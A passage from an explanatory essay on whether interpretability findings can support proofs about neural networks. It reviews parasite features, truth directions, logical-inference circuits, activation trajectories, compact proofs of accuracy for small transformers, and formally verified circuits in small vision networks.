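Another reply is to test the map on cases it was not trained on. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map did badly when the test prompts used different names from the training prompts, as one would expect from a lookup table. Geiger and colleagues also think that generalisation and prediction are the best way to explore which maps to allow. This is a sensible way to choose between explanations, but success on new names gives only a statistical estimate of how well the map works and doesn't show that it works on every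 input.

Linear maps can also be trivial. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a rule that no competent model of English follows, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. They imagine giving a normal model an extra neuron that records the subject's gender. No other part of the model reads this neuron, so the model's behaviour stays the same.

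For example, suppose the idle neuron g is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the activation n makes the verb plural when it is positive. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so n is −1 for both. We can recode the pair (g, n) with the reversible linear map u = g, w = n − g.

| | g | n | u | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| The woman | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| The man, with u from the woman | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

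To convert the last row back, the experimenter computes n = w + g = 1, and the model writes "are". Swapping a coordinate that tracks gender changed the verb's number because the recoding linked gender to number. The model has no mechanism that uses gender to choose the verb, although the result makes it look as if it does.

The general theorem in *Parasite Features* assumes two directions in the same layer, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that steers the output. If the inputs form tight, well-separated groups along the first direction, there is a linear map that links the two directions and passes the swap test, whether or not the network connects them. Under stricter conditions, the map can be a pure rotation.

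Real models already contain suitable activations, so no one has to add a neuron. Sutter and colleagues trained a map that rotates Pythia-1b's activations and then applies a linear map to just two of the new coordinates. Swapping one coordinate could then make the subject's gender control whether a singular or a plural verb was more likely.

Their other case is more troubling because the mechanism was plausible. To add 27 and 64, a model might compute a "carry the one" signal, and an interpretability benchmark had proposed looking for it. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping in the signal from a sum without a carry should turn the answer 91 into 81. Pure rotations had failed to find such a signal, but the slightly more flexible map found one. The model normally gets 99.1 per cent of these sums right. With the two dimensions of the supposed signal removed, it still got 98.8 per cent right, compared with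 about 99.1 per cent after the removal of two random dimensions. The model hardly needs the signal that appears to control its answers. (Networks can compensate for missing parts, so the authors treat this as strong evidence and not as proof.)

They also found a way to tell the two situations apart. For a genuine feature, such as the one that links a plural subject to a plural verb, the activations from ordinary prompts already lie in the region that produces each prompt's own output. For a parasite feature, the activations differ between prompts along one direction, but the output changes along a perpendicular one.

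A compliance proof could easily go wrong here. Suppose researchers find a direction that separates prompts containing personal data from other prompts, and show that swapping activations along it makes a model refuse or answer. A parasite feature could pass that test. A proof with the premise "the model refuses because it detects personal data" would then describe a mechanism the model doesn't use.

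### Truth directions

None of the tasks so far involves premises in words. An argument is made of statements that can be true or false, so one way to look for logic is to compare a model's activations on true and false statements. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did this in *The Geometry of Truth* (2024), using LLaMA-2 models and short statements on subjects such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. A linear probe trained on one subject often worked on another. Shifting activations along the direction they found could also make the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

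The map in this case is simple, and the interventions give some evidence of control. But the direction may not be the internal predicate that a rule like "do not deceive the user" would need. The statements were short and uncontroversial, so a direction that separates the true ones from the false ones might instead track whether most people would accept them, which for such statements is nearly the same as whether they are true.

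Logic can help find such a direction. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels. It searches for scores that behave like probabilities, so that the scores of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues then proved that features unrelated to truth can be equally consistent. For example, a feature could assign 1 to plain statements about cities and to negated statements about anything else, and 0 to the rest. The scores of a statement and its negation would then add up to 1 whether or not the statement is true.

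Even a perfect truth direction would only label single statements, whereas validity requires the labels to constrain one another. If a model's activations mark both "if the valve is open, the tank drains" and "the valve is open" as true, they must also mark "the tank drains" as true, and the same must hold for every rule and fact in the domain. Control also requires the label on the conclusion to depend on the labels on the premises. A model that had memorised that this tank drains would label all three statements correctly without inferring the third from the other two. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models treat single proof steps inconsistently, which is a reason to doubt that the labels constrain one another reliably.

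### Circuits for logical inference

Circuit studies come closer to identifying individual steps. Guan Zhe Hong and colleagues gave Mistral and Gemma models, with up to 27 billion weights, small problems in propositional logic. Each problem contains a few rules, such as "A or B implies C", and some facts, and the model must determine whether C is true. By swapping activations between related problems, they found a sparse set of attention heads that fall into four groups with different functions. The first group locates the rule that the question is about, the second moves information about that rule to where it is used, the third processes the relevant facts, and the fourth selects the answer.

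This looks much like applying a rule, and the swaps provide evidence of control. However, the heads are described in ordinary language. A description such as "processes the facts" cannot be a line in a derivation, so nobody can yet check whether one step entails the next. The problems also come from a narrow template, so it is unclear whether the findings apply to other kinds of problems.

Geonhee Kim, Marco Valentino and André Freitas (2024) studied syllogisms, in which two premises share a middle term. For example, "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply "all A are C". In the models they examined, a circuit suppresses the middle term B, which appears twice, leaving C to complete "therefore, all A are".

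Suppressing the repeated term gives the right answer, but a mechanism that did only this would also conclude "all A are C" from "all A are B" and "all C are B". That inference is invalid, since all cats and all dogs are animals but cats are not dogs. No number of valid syllogisms of the first kind would reveal the problem, because the circuit and the logic agree on all of them. To draw valid inferences, the mechanism must handle any premises that can reach it correctly, including those from which nothing follows.

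Kim and colleagues also found that attention heads carrying general knowledge interfere with the circuit, so the believability of a conclusion affects the result. They conclude that the mechanism transfers across subject matter to some extent but is not an abstract logical rule. In a proof, entailment depends only on the form of the premises. If believability can change the model's result, the statements assigned to the premises are not enough to determine its next step.

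### The shape of a trajectory

Other studies measure the path that activations take instead of examining individual heads. In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether texts with the same logical structure produce similar paths when their topics differ. They had GPT-5 write 30 abstract derivations of 8 to 16 steps and then rewrite them for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, which gave 2,430 sequences in total. One derivation begins with "A implies B" and "B implies C", later adds the fact A, and derives B and then C. In the weather version, moisture gathering over a city leads to thunderclouds, and thunderclouds lead to heavy rain. In the finance version, a company with enough income to cover its interest payments counts as able to pay, and if a company is able to pay, the bank will approve a loan.

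The models read these texts but did not write them. For each step t, the researchers averaged the last layer's activations over the step's tokens to get a vector yₜ. This is the step's position. Its velocity is the change from the previous step, yₜ − yₜ₋₁. The curvature at a step is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through three successive positions, so a sharp turn gives a high value and a straight line gives zero. They then compared pairs of texts. A similarity of 1 means that the two paths agree completely on the measure in question, and a similarity near 0 means that they are unrelated. The figures for Qwen3 0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, are typical:

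| What the texts share | Position | Velocity | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical skeleton | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Logical skeleton, steps shuffled | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Language has the most influence on the path's position, but the logical skeleton has the most influence on its velocity and curvature. The pattern was much the same in five other models, the largest with 8 billion weights. Zhou and colleagues conclude that logic governs the path's velocity, and that training on next-word prediction alone can lead a model to internalise logical structure.

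The pattern seems real, but the conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A velocity similarity of 0.17 corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees, so even in texts with the same skeleton, the steps are typically nearly perpendicular to each other. More importantly, texts with the same skeleton share more than their logic. Their third lines are both general rules, their fifth lines are both plain facts, and in the published examples the sixth line of each cites lines 1 and 5 by number, in both English and German. A model that tracked only sentence types and line numbers would also produce similar paths. Shuffling the steps would destroy that similarity too, so the control doesn't show whether the model is tracking logic or only these surface features.

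The study meets few of the four demands and does not claim to meet more. Velocity and curvature are simple formulas fixed in advance, which is an advantage over a trained map, but they do not assign statements to activations. The study explicitly states that it does not match particular rules of inference to particular movements. It changed no activations, so it provides no evidence of control. The texts already contain every step of the derivation, so the path could reflect the written argument without the model carrying out any part of it.

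*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) records the last layer's activation at every token in more than 25,000 pieces of written reasoning about law, science, programming and mathematics, produced by Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. In law, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95 per cent of the variation fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger, and the average alignment between the directions of the activation paths rose from 0.72 to 0.94. In science and mathematics, the number of dimensions hardly changed. Anderson interprets the change in law as legal reasoning "crystallising" with scale.

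Two models are weak evidence for a claim about scale, especially when they come from different releases. The figure of 501 also appears for mathematics in both models and for law in the smaller one, so the measurement may have a ceiling. Legal answers may also have become more uniform in style. Standard wording would probably produce a low-dimensional, well-aligned set of paths, as would sound legal reasoning.

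In the same study, a trained operator predicts the activation at the end of a piece of reasoning from the activations at the start. With a trained probe to turn the prediction into an answer, it got 63.6 per cent of held-out legal classification tasks right, 10 percentage points better than the baselines. The premises of a valid argument also fix its conclusion, so predicting the end from the start is possible whether or not the steps in between are a derivation. The result therefore doesn't show that the written steps play no part in reaching the answer.

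Anderson also reports that successive movements tend to point in partly opposite directions, with an average similarity of about −0.4 in every subject and both models. Zhou and colleagues instead describe the path as a smooth flow. Both can be right, since one study measures every token and the other averages over whole sentences. But then the path's shape depends on how it is measured, and we can't learn much about logic from whether it is smooth or zigzags.

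All of these measurements could come out the same for a good argument and a bad one. Compare two short texts about the weather:

- If moisture gathers, thunderclouds develop. Moisture is gathering. So thunderclouds develop.
- If moisture gathers, thunderclouds develop. Thunderclouds are developing. So moisture is gathering.

Both arguments consist of a conditional, a fact and a conclusion, in the same order and with nearly the same words. Only the first preserves truth, because its premises entail its conclusion. In the second, thunderclouds might form for some other reason. Similarity between trajectories is a correlation with the form of a text, and it can be high without distinguishing the two arguments. A relation that preserves truth has to distinguish them, whether the subject is weather, finance or personal data.

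Researchers could test this by pairing each skeleton with an invalid version that has the same sentence types and line references, and fixing a simple map from activations to statements using only some of the topics. They would then replace the activation for "moisture is gathering" while the model works out the conclusion itself. On the valid text, the model should stop predicting thunderclouds but not start predicting clear skies. On the invalid version, the model should not predict thunderclouds even before the replacement.

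## Does understanding a network's mechanism make a proof shorter?

On small networks, understanding the mechanism has made proofs much shorter, although the shorter proofs usually guarantee less. These proofs need only an approximate explanation of the network and a proven limit on how far the network can depart from it. They do not treat activations as statements that entail one another. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and tried it on transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers.

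### A verifier that takes an explanation

Let θ be a network's weights and π an explanation of the network, written so that a program can read it. The verifier is a program V that returns a number satisfying

V(θ, π) ≤ accuracy of the network with weights θ,

whatever θ and π are. This is the form in Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Gross and colleagues build the explanation into the program, so their verifiers take only the weights. Either way, the verifier is sound because it never takes the explanation on trust. A false explanation can lower the number it returns, but can't push it above the true accuracy.

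Two verifiers work without any explanation of the network's mechanism. One always returns 0 as a lower bound on accuracy, which is correct for every network but uninformative (researchers call such a bound vacuous). The other runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy. In *40*, a podcast episode about this work, Gross described a compromise to Filan (2025). The verifier runs some of the inputs and counts the rest as wrong, so with half the computation, the highest accuracy it can guarantee is 50 per cent. An explanation is useful if it lets a verifier guarantee a higher accuracy than this with the same computation.

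The proof consists of a general argument, on paper, that V never returns too high a number, and a record of running V on a particular network. The record is far longer, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the computation V performs. They don't count the time people spend studying the network to find the proof, because length measures only how hard the proof is to check. They reason in exact arithmetic and leave rounding errors to later work.

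### Finding the largest of four numbers

The networks have one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Each input is a sequence of K numbers between 0 and 63, and the network must give the largest number the highest score. With K = 4, there are 16,777,216 (64⁴) possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds, and the networks were right on an average of 99.92 per cent of all inputs.

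The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, attention grows about 3.4-fold with each increase of 1, so 42 gets roughly 12 times as much as 40. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and the last number, where the network produces its answer, hardly affects how attention is shared out. When the researchers split the table of attention scores into independent patterns, the strongest was about 620 times as strong as the next.

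Running every input takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Take the sequence 17, 42, 5, 30 and some wrong answer c. The score of c minus the score of 42 is

(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄).

Each w is the positive weight that attention gives to one of the four numbers, and each d measures how much copying that number favours c over 42. The last number also affects the scores directly, through the residual stream, and each d can include this effect. The network is right if the result is negative for every c. The denominator is positive, so the result has the same sign as the numerator, to which 17 and 5 contribute one term each. If order makes no difference, replacing whichever of 17 and 5 has the smaller term with the other cannot lower the numerator. So if the network is right on 17, 42, 17,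 30 and on 5, 42, 5, 30, it is also right on 17, 42, 5, 30.

The verifier therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ such combinations, about 262,000, each with a few possible counts of the third number. Because order matters slightly, the verifier assumes the worst order each time. This cubic proof (the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size) takes about 2²⁵ operations and guarantees 95.3 per cent accuracy. By the same estimates, that much computation would run the network on only about four sequences.

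A still shorter proof can't check every triple, so it uses the finding that a number well below the largest gets very little attention. The verifier treats all such third numbers as one case and assumes that copying any of them does as much damage as copying the worst. This doesn't work for numbers close to the largest. For example, an average network given 41, 42, 41, 41 would put only about 53 per cent of its attention on 42. The verifier counts sequences as wrong when the third number is too close to the largest, which is partly why the bound falls to 70.2 per cent.

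Some of the loss came from a crude way of combining bounds, which Gross and colleagues could fix. Suppose a score has two parts, y and z − y, where y is between 0 and 10 and z is between 0 and 1. Their sum is z, which is never below 0. A verifier that minimises the parts separately, as interval arithmetic does, gets 0 + (−10) = −10. If it first moves the second part's average over z, ½ − y, into the first part, the two minimums are ½ and −½, and the bound is 0. Without this trick, the bound on accuracy would have been 34.9 per cent.

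| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average over 151 networks | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Below cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Below cubic, with cheaper bounds on attention and on the last number's direct effect | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

The last row is a poor tradeoff at this size because the guarantee drops sharply while the computation hardly changes. The researchers could not find a bound for the copying step that takes little computation, so the verifier still has to multiply out that step's matrices, which limits how much computation it can save elsewhere.

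The advantage over running every input grows quickly with K. For K = 20 there are about 10³⁶ sequences, and running them all would take around 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof covers all of them, took less than two minutes, and guaranteed an accuracy of 88.4 per cent on average.

### Understanding, length and tightness

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to all 151 networks. They measured how much understanding each strategy uses by counting its unexplained dimensions, which are the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the assumed structure were exactly right. Running every input assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, or about a billion numbers. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer unexplained dimensions. Nobody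 could shorten the part of the proof that covers the copying step, and nobody fully understood how that step worked.

This supports the idea that short proofs need understanding, but less strongly than 102 strategies might suggest. One hundred of them are variants of a single scheme, and people who had already studied the mechanism designed all 102. The comparison therefore can't rule out that a program could find a short proof without interpreting the network. Branch and bound already skips large numbers of cases without interpreting anything. In conversation with Filan, Gross made the stronger but unproven claim that finding reasonably short proofs is "understanding-complete", meaning that anyone who can find them must understand the network.

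More faithful explanations also give tighter bounds for proofs of the same length. Several proof strategies approximate the table of attention scores by its strongest pattern, and this approximation is more accurate for some networks than for others. The bound tended to be tighter in networks where the strongest pattern was more dominant. This dominance accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in the bound between networks in the clearest group of proofs, and 22 per cent for K = 20.

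When all the strategies are pooled, the relation reverses, and more understanding goes with looser bounds. The strategies that use the most understanding also produce the shortest proofs and discard the most detail. So comparing a loose bound from a short proof with a tight bound from a long one doesn't by itself show which explanation is better.

### How small errors compound

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless error. Once they subtract the dominant pattern from the attention scores, the remainder looks almost random. It is small and seems to do nothing useful, but it isn't zero, so a proof has to show that it never matters.

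Suppose a verifier must bound a sum of 10,000 terms, each either 0.001 or −0.001. If the signs are random, the size of the sum is typically around 0.1, but a verifier that knows only the size of each term has to allow for a sum as large as 10. Adding up the terms would give the exact answer, but a compact proof is meant to avoid that computation. In the number-picking networks, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which is a simple pattern plus a small remainder. When the researchers bounded each remainder separately and assumed the worst about how the remainders combine, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude above the real error, and the accuracy bound became vacuous.

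Depth makes this worse. Suppose each layer departs from its explanation by at most δ and can enlarge an existing error by at most a factor of K (a different K from the number of inputs above). The error after layer l then satisfies

ε_l ≤ K ε_{l−1} + δ.

With no initial error, δ = 0.01 and K = 2, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. It exceeds 10 after ten layers and is nearly 700 million after 36, the depth of OpenAI's larger open model. If K were 1, the bound after 36 layers would be only 0.36. A real network may behave much more like the K = 1 case, but the verifier can't assume this without a proof.

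For networks this small, multiplying out the matrices is feasible. Gross told Filan that this stops being true once non-linear steps such as ReLUs come between the matrices, because a verifier must then consider how those steps interact, which can take as much computation as running every input. He suggests retraining networks to suppress the noise, though some of it comes from circuits that are useful on other inputs. Another option is to replace worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of typical behavior, which gives up the certainty of a proof.

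### Modular addition and group operations

The networks that pick the largest number have no MLP, so Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, took on a task that needs one. Their network adds two numbers a and b and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers knew which wave-like signals enter and leave the MLP, but not how its 512 neurons turn one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like one thin rectangle under a curve, and that adding up the rectangles approximates the integral

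∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

taken over a full turn of φ, where k is one of a few frequencies and c is a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum, so the network gives that answer the highest score.

This explanation allows a short proof. The verifier handles a linear part of the calculation separately, and the remaining curve has a slope of at most 2. A rectangle that matches the curve's height at one point is therefore wrong by at most twice the distance from that point. This limit is the same for every a, b and c, so a single pass over the neurons covers all 3,481 inputs. In the most closely studied network, the upper bound on the relative error is 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency, which is more than ten times the measured error of 3 to 5 per cent. The bound covers only this part of the MLP's calculation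 and doesn't guarantee how often the whole network answers correctly.

Wu and colleagues obtained guarantees for whole networks on a harder mathematical task. Given two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects, their networks must identify the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. There are 14,400 possible pairs. The verifier uses the explanation to build an idealised network with perfect symmetry, so one run is enough to find the margin by which the right answer outscores the others on every pair. It then calculates how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin on a pair is larger than this difference, the real network must be right on that pair. The share of pairs that pass this test is a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

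They trained 100 networks and got a bound of at least 95 per cent for 45 of them. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds to run every pair, and the gap would widen for larger groups. The bound was 0 for about half of the networks. Many of those differed from the explanation in specific ways, such as lacking some of the neurons it requires. An older explanation of the same task gave a bound of 0 for every network.

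### An attempt on a small language model

The largest networks with such proofs so far are tiny compared with language models, and people wrote the proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate the proofs for TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. The method uses a crosscoder, a separately trained network that describes the activations at many layers at once as a combination of a few features, out of 1,536 possible ones. The proof would start from the performance the model would have if the crosscoder were perfect, then bound the crosscoder's error layer by layer with the recursion above.

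The saving depends on bounding the effect of each feature separately, which fails when features interact. If one feature adds 2 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 2, the ReLU outputs 0. Applying the ReLU to each contribution separately and adding the results gives 2 + 0 = 2. Such errors are large in practice. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron accounts for only about 30 per cent of the total feature strength there.

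Penalising interactions during training raised this share to 80 per cent, but also raised the crosscoder's reconstruction error by about a fifth. The bound for the whole model remained vacuous, and the researchers do not expect their current procedure to do better. They had explicit interaction bounds only for the MLPs, not for attention or normalisation. They got non-vacuous bounds within single MLP layers, which is consistent with errors that are tolerable in one layer but too large after several.

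### Proof length as a score for explanations

Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and gradually became a way to grade explanations. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a tight bound, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a test of accuracy and simplicity together. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a list of every output is perfectly accurate and "the network does something" is very simple.

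A score of this kind would be most useful if AI systems did the interpreting. A language model can label thousands of neurons with plausible descriptions, and it is hard to tell how many are right. Plausibility alone can't get a better bound from a sound verifier. Standard swap tests can also be too lenient. Wu and colleagues repeated earlier causal interventions on a network that could not work as the older explanation described. The results still supported that explanation, but the compact proof gave it no credit.

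A bad score is harder to interpret, because it can come from a false explanation or from a clumsy conversion of an informal explanation into a verifier. Wu and colleagues admit that their conversion of the older explanation may have been needlessly pessimistic, and that the explanation does contain some true observations. Even a correct explanation can score badly if the network also contains structureless noise. Such an explanation might be all that a person wants to know about how the network works and still prove very little.

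The score also has two parts, length and tightness, with no fixed rule for weighing one against the other. The cubic proof guarantees 95.3 per cent, while the shorter one guarantees 70.2 per cent with a sixteenth of the computation, and the method doesn't determine which reflects the better explanation. Comparisons are clear only when one proof is both shorter and tighter, or when two have the same length. Gross and colleagues also concede that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight about the networks.

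### Average accuracy and rules without exceptions

A proof that bounds average accuracy is weaker than a proof that a rule holds on every input. With the cubic proof's bound of 95.3 per cent, the network might still be wrong on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences. A better proof could not rule out all of these errors, because the average network is wrong on about 13,000 sequences. Only a bound of 100 per cent would prove compliance. Wu and colleagues got that bound for at least one of their networks, where the verifier proved the answer correct on all 14,400 pairs.

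Sampling is usually the better choice if only average accuracy matters. A few thousand random sequences would give a closer estimate than the cubic proof does, without any explanation of the mechanism. The proof adds certainty about particular inputs. The verifier divides the inputs into cases and checks whether the network must be right in each, so a failure in one case doesn't affect the guarantee for another. Users who care more about some inputs can give those cases more weight without changing the proof strategy, though the bound may get worse. They can also drop the average and declare a domain D that contains only the cases that passed, where the rule holds without exception even if the network breaks it elsewhere.

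## Can a circuit be proved to do what its explanation says?

An explanation built around a circuit is correct only if the circuit behaves like the whole network and each part of the circuit does what its label describes. Researchers have proved that some circuits behave like their networks, but only in small vision networks and for tiny changes to the image. They still mostly rely on samples to judge whether the labels are right. In large language models, they rely on samples to check both conditions.

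### Circuit explanations of large language models

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for better units to study. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Many of these directions, called sparse features, respond to something a person can name, such as a city or a kind of programming error. The features always leave part of the activation unexplained.

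An attribution graph links features into a circuit for one prompt. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million sparse features. For each prompt, they held the attention patterns fixed, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another easy to calculate. They then kept the strongest effects. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento. The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model wasn't relying only on the two-step inference.

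The graph leaves out much of the computation behind the path through Texas, even though the path looks like a short argument. It treats the attention patterns as fixed, so it doesn't show why the heads attended where they did. It also contains error nodes, which stand for whatever the features failed to reproduce. In a companion paper on the method, the best substitute for a smaller model was run without these error terms and predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A compliance proof would have to account for the whole computation on every prompt in the declared domain.

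By 2026 these tools provided evidence in safety work, but not proof. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 included interventions on the model's internal representations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had deprioritized sparse autoencoders after finding in 2025 that simple linear probes detected harmful intent in prompts better. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

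### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a circuit that matches the network perfectly may not be the only one that does. A toy network from Hadad and colleagues shows why. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components:

v₁ = x₂,  v₂ = v₃ = x₁,  v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂,  v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which is 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they are equal. The output is the XOR of all six components. Equal bits cancel, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is always x₂.

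The circuit {v₁} copies x₂. The circuit {v₂, v₄} shares no component with {v₁} but also produces x₂, by computing x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂). Both match the network on all four inputs, but they suggest incompatible explanations. If x₁ recorded an applicant's sex, {v₁} would suggest that the network ignores it, while {v₂, v₄} would suggest that the network uses it and then cancels it out.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in small trained networks. They used networks that compute simple Boolean functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They tested two strategies. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it. The second is to start with an algorithm and find activations that match it in swap tests. Neither strategy singled out one explanation. With the first, several circuits reproduced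 the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm matched different sets of activations equally well.

Nobody can list every candidate circuit in a large language model, but the ambiguity appears there too. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) says that different ways of doing the analysis can yield different circuits for the same behaviour, and calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery.

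Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation has to be unique, since one that supports correct predictions and successful interventions may be good enough. Proving compliance with a rule about inputs and outputs doesn't require a unique explanation. A proof based on {v₂, v₄} establishes that the output is x₂ just as well as one based on {v₁}, provided that the circuit agrees with the network on every permitted input. But if the rule is about an internal state, such as what the model takes to be true, the choice of circuit could change whether the model is judged to comply.

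### Running the circuit beside the network

Hadad and colleagues proved agreement between circuit and network for four small vision networks. A standard verifier takes one network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output, whereas agreement is a relation between two networks. They therefore joined the two. In their siamese encoding, a copy of the circuit sits beside the full network, with every component outside the circuit fixed at a constant. Both halves receive the same image, and the combined network outputs both sets of scores. For a classifier, the verifier then has to prove that

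|f_G(z)ₖ − f_C(z)ₖ| ≤ δ for every z in Z.

Here f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit, k is the correct class and δ is a tolerance. Z contains every image whose pixels each differ from the corresponding pixels of a chosen image by at most ε, and the condition can cover several chosen images at once. They call a circuit "input-robust" if it meets this condition.

Joining the two networks can give much tighter bounds than bounding each score separately, because both scores are then written in terms of the same pixels and their shared terms can cancel.

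Input robustness still depends on the constants that replace activations outside the circuit. Zero is an arbitrary choice, and an average may be a value that never occurs. Patching robustness removes this dependence within a neighbourhood Z by using activations that the network produces on images in Z. The circuit runs on a fixed image x while the full network runs on a second image z, and extra connections copy the activations of all non-circuit components from the full network into the circuit. The verifier must show that, for every z in Z, the circuit's score on x stays within δ of the full network's score on x, which covers infinitely many replacement values.

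The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and goes through its components from the last layer to the first. It removes a component only if the verifier proves that the condition still holds without it. Every circuit the search returns therefore comes with a proof that it meets the condition.

### Sampled and proved circuits compared

For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search with a test that needs less computation and checks the score difference only on a batch of three images. They then used the verifier to count how many of the resulting circuits were faithful throughout the neighbourhoods of those images.

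| Network's task | Components | Largest pixel change | Sampled circuits: size | Sampled: faithful throughout | Sampled: seconds | Proved circuits: size | Proved: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 | 15.8 | 612 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 | 29.6 | 991 |
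| TaxiNet (guiding a taxiing aircraft) | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 | 6.8 | 180 |

(A filter is a small pattern detector that the network slides across the image. The paper also gives 31 neurons for the MNIST network, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

All the proved circuits were faithful throughout, but the search guarantees that, so the sampled circuits are more informative. Most of them failed on some image that a person could hardly tell from the original. Three images are a small sample, though, and a search that also tried deliberately altered copies would probably do better. The figures show that a quick check on a few images is a poor guide to nearby images, but they don't establish how reliable testing is in general.

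The proofs took far more computation than sampling. Each CIFAR-10 circuit took nearly 50 minutes, about 13,000 times as long. The networks are also tiny. The MNIST network has 10,479 weights, and OpenAI's larger open language model has about 11 million times as many. The neighbourhoods are small too. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.015 is about four of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The proofs don't cover a new photograph of the same object.

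The circuits quickly become less useful as the neighbourhood grows. When each MNIST pixel could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the sampled circuits stayed faithful, and the proved circuits kept an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons. Proofs about circuits that large are still valid, but the circuits hardly simplify the network.

The patching tests gave similar results. When the search fixed the other components at zero, between 38.0 and 58.0 per cent of the circuits were patching-robust, depending on the network. When it fixed them at their averages, the range was 33.3 to 63.3 per cent. The percentages exclude checks that timed out, which made up 31 per cent of the checks for CIFAR-10. The proved circuits were similar in size to the others, but for CIFAR-10, where the tolerance was much tighter, all three methods kept about 65 of the 72 filters.

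Staying within the tolerance also doesn't guarantee that the circuit makes the same decision as the network. In the main CIFAR-10 and MNIST tests, δ was 2. If the network scores the correct class only 1 point above its nearest rival, the circuit could score the correct class 2 points lower and choose the rival. Hadad and colleagues therefore tested another condition on MNIST, under which the correct class must stay ahead of the runner-up by at least half the original margin. Sampled circuits with about 5 neurons met it in 73.0 per cent of cases, while the proved circuits had about 12 neurons. This condition compares only two classes, but it is closer to what a compliance proof needs, because Somani's condition for replacing a model with its circuit is that the two make the same decision.

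### Four kinds of minimality

People generally find a smaller circuit easier to understand, but "as small as possible" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four, which the XOR network can illustrate:

- A *quasi-minimal* circuit has at least one component that it can't lose. In {v₁, v₆}, v₁ is essential but v₆ is not.
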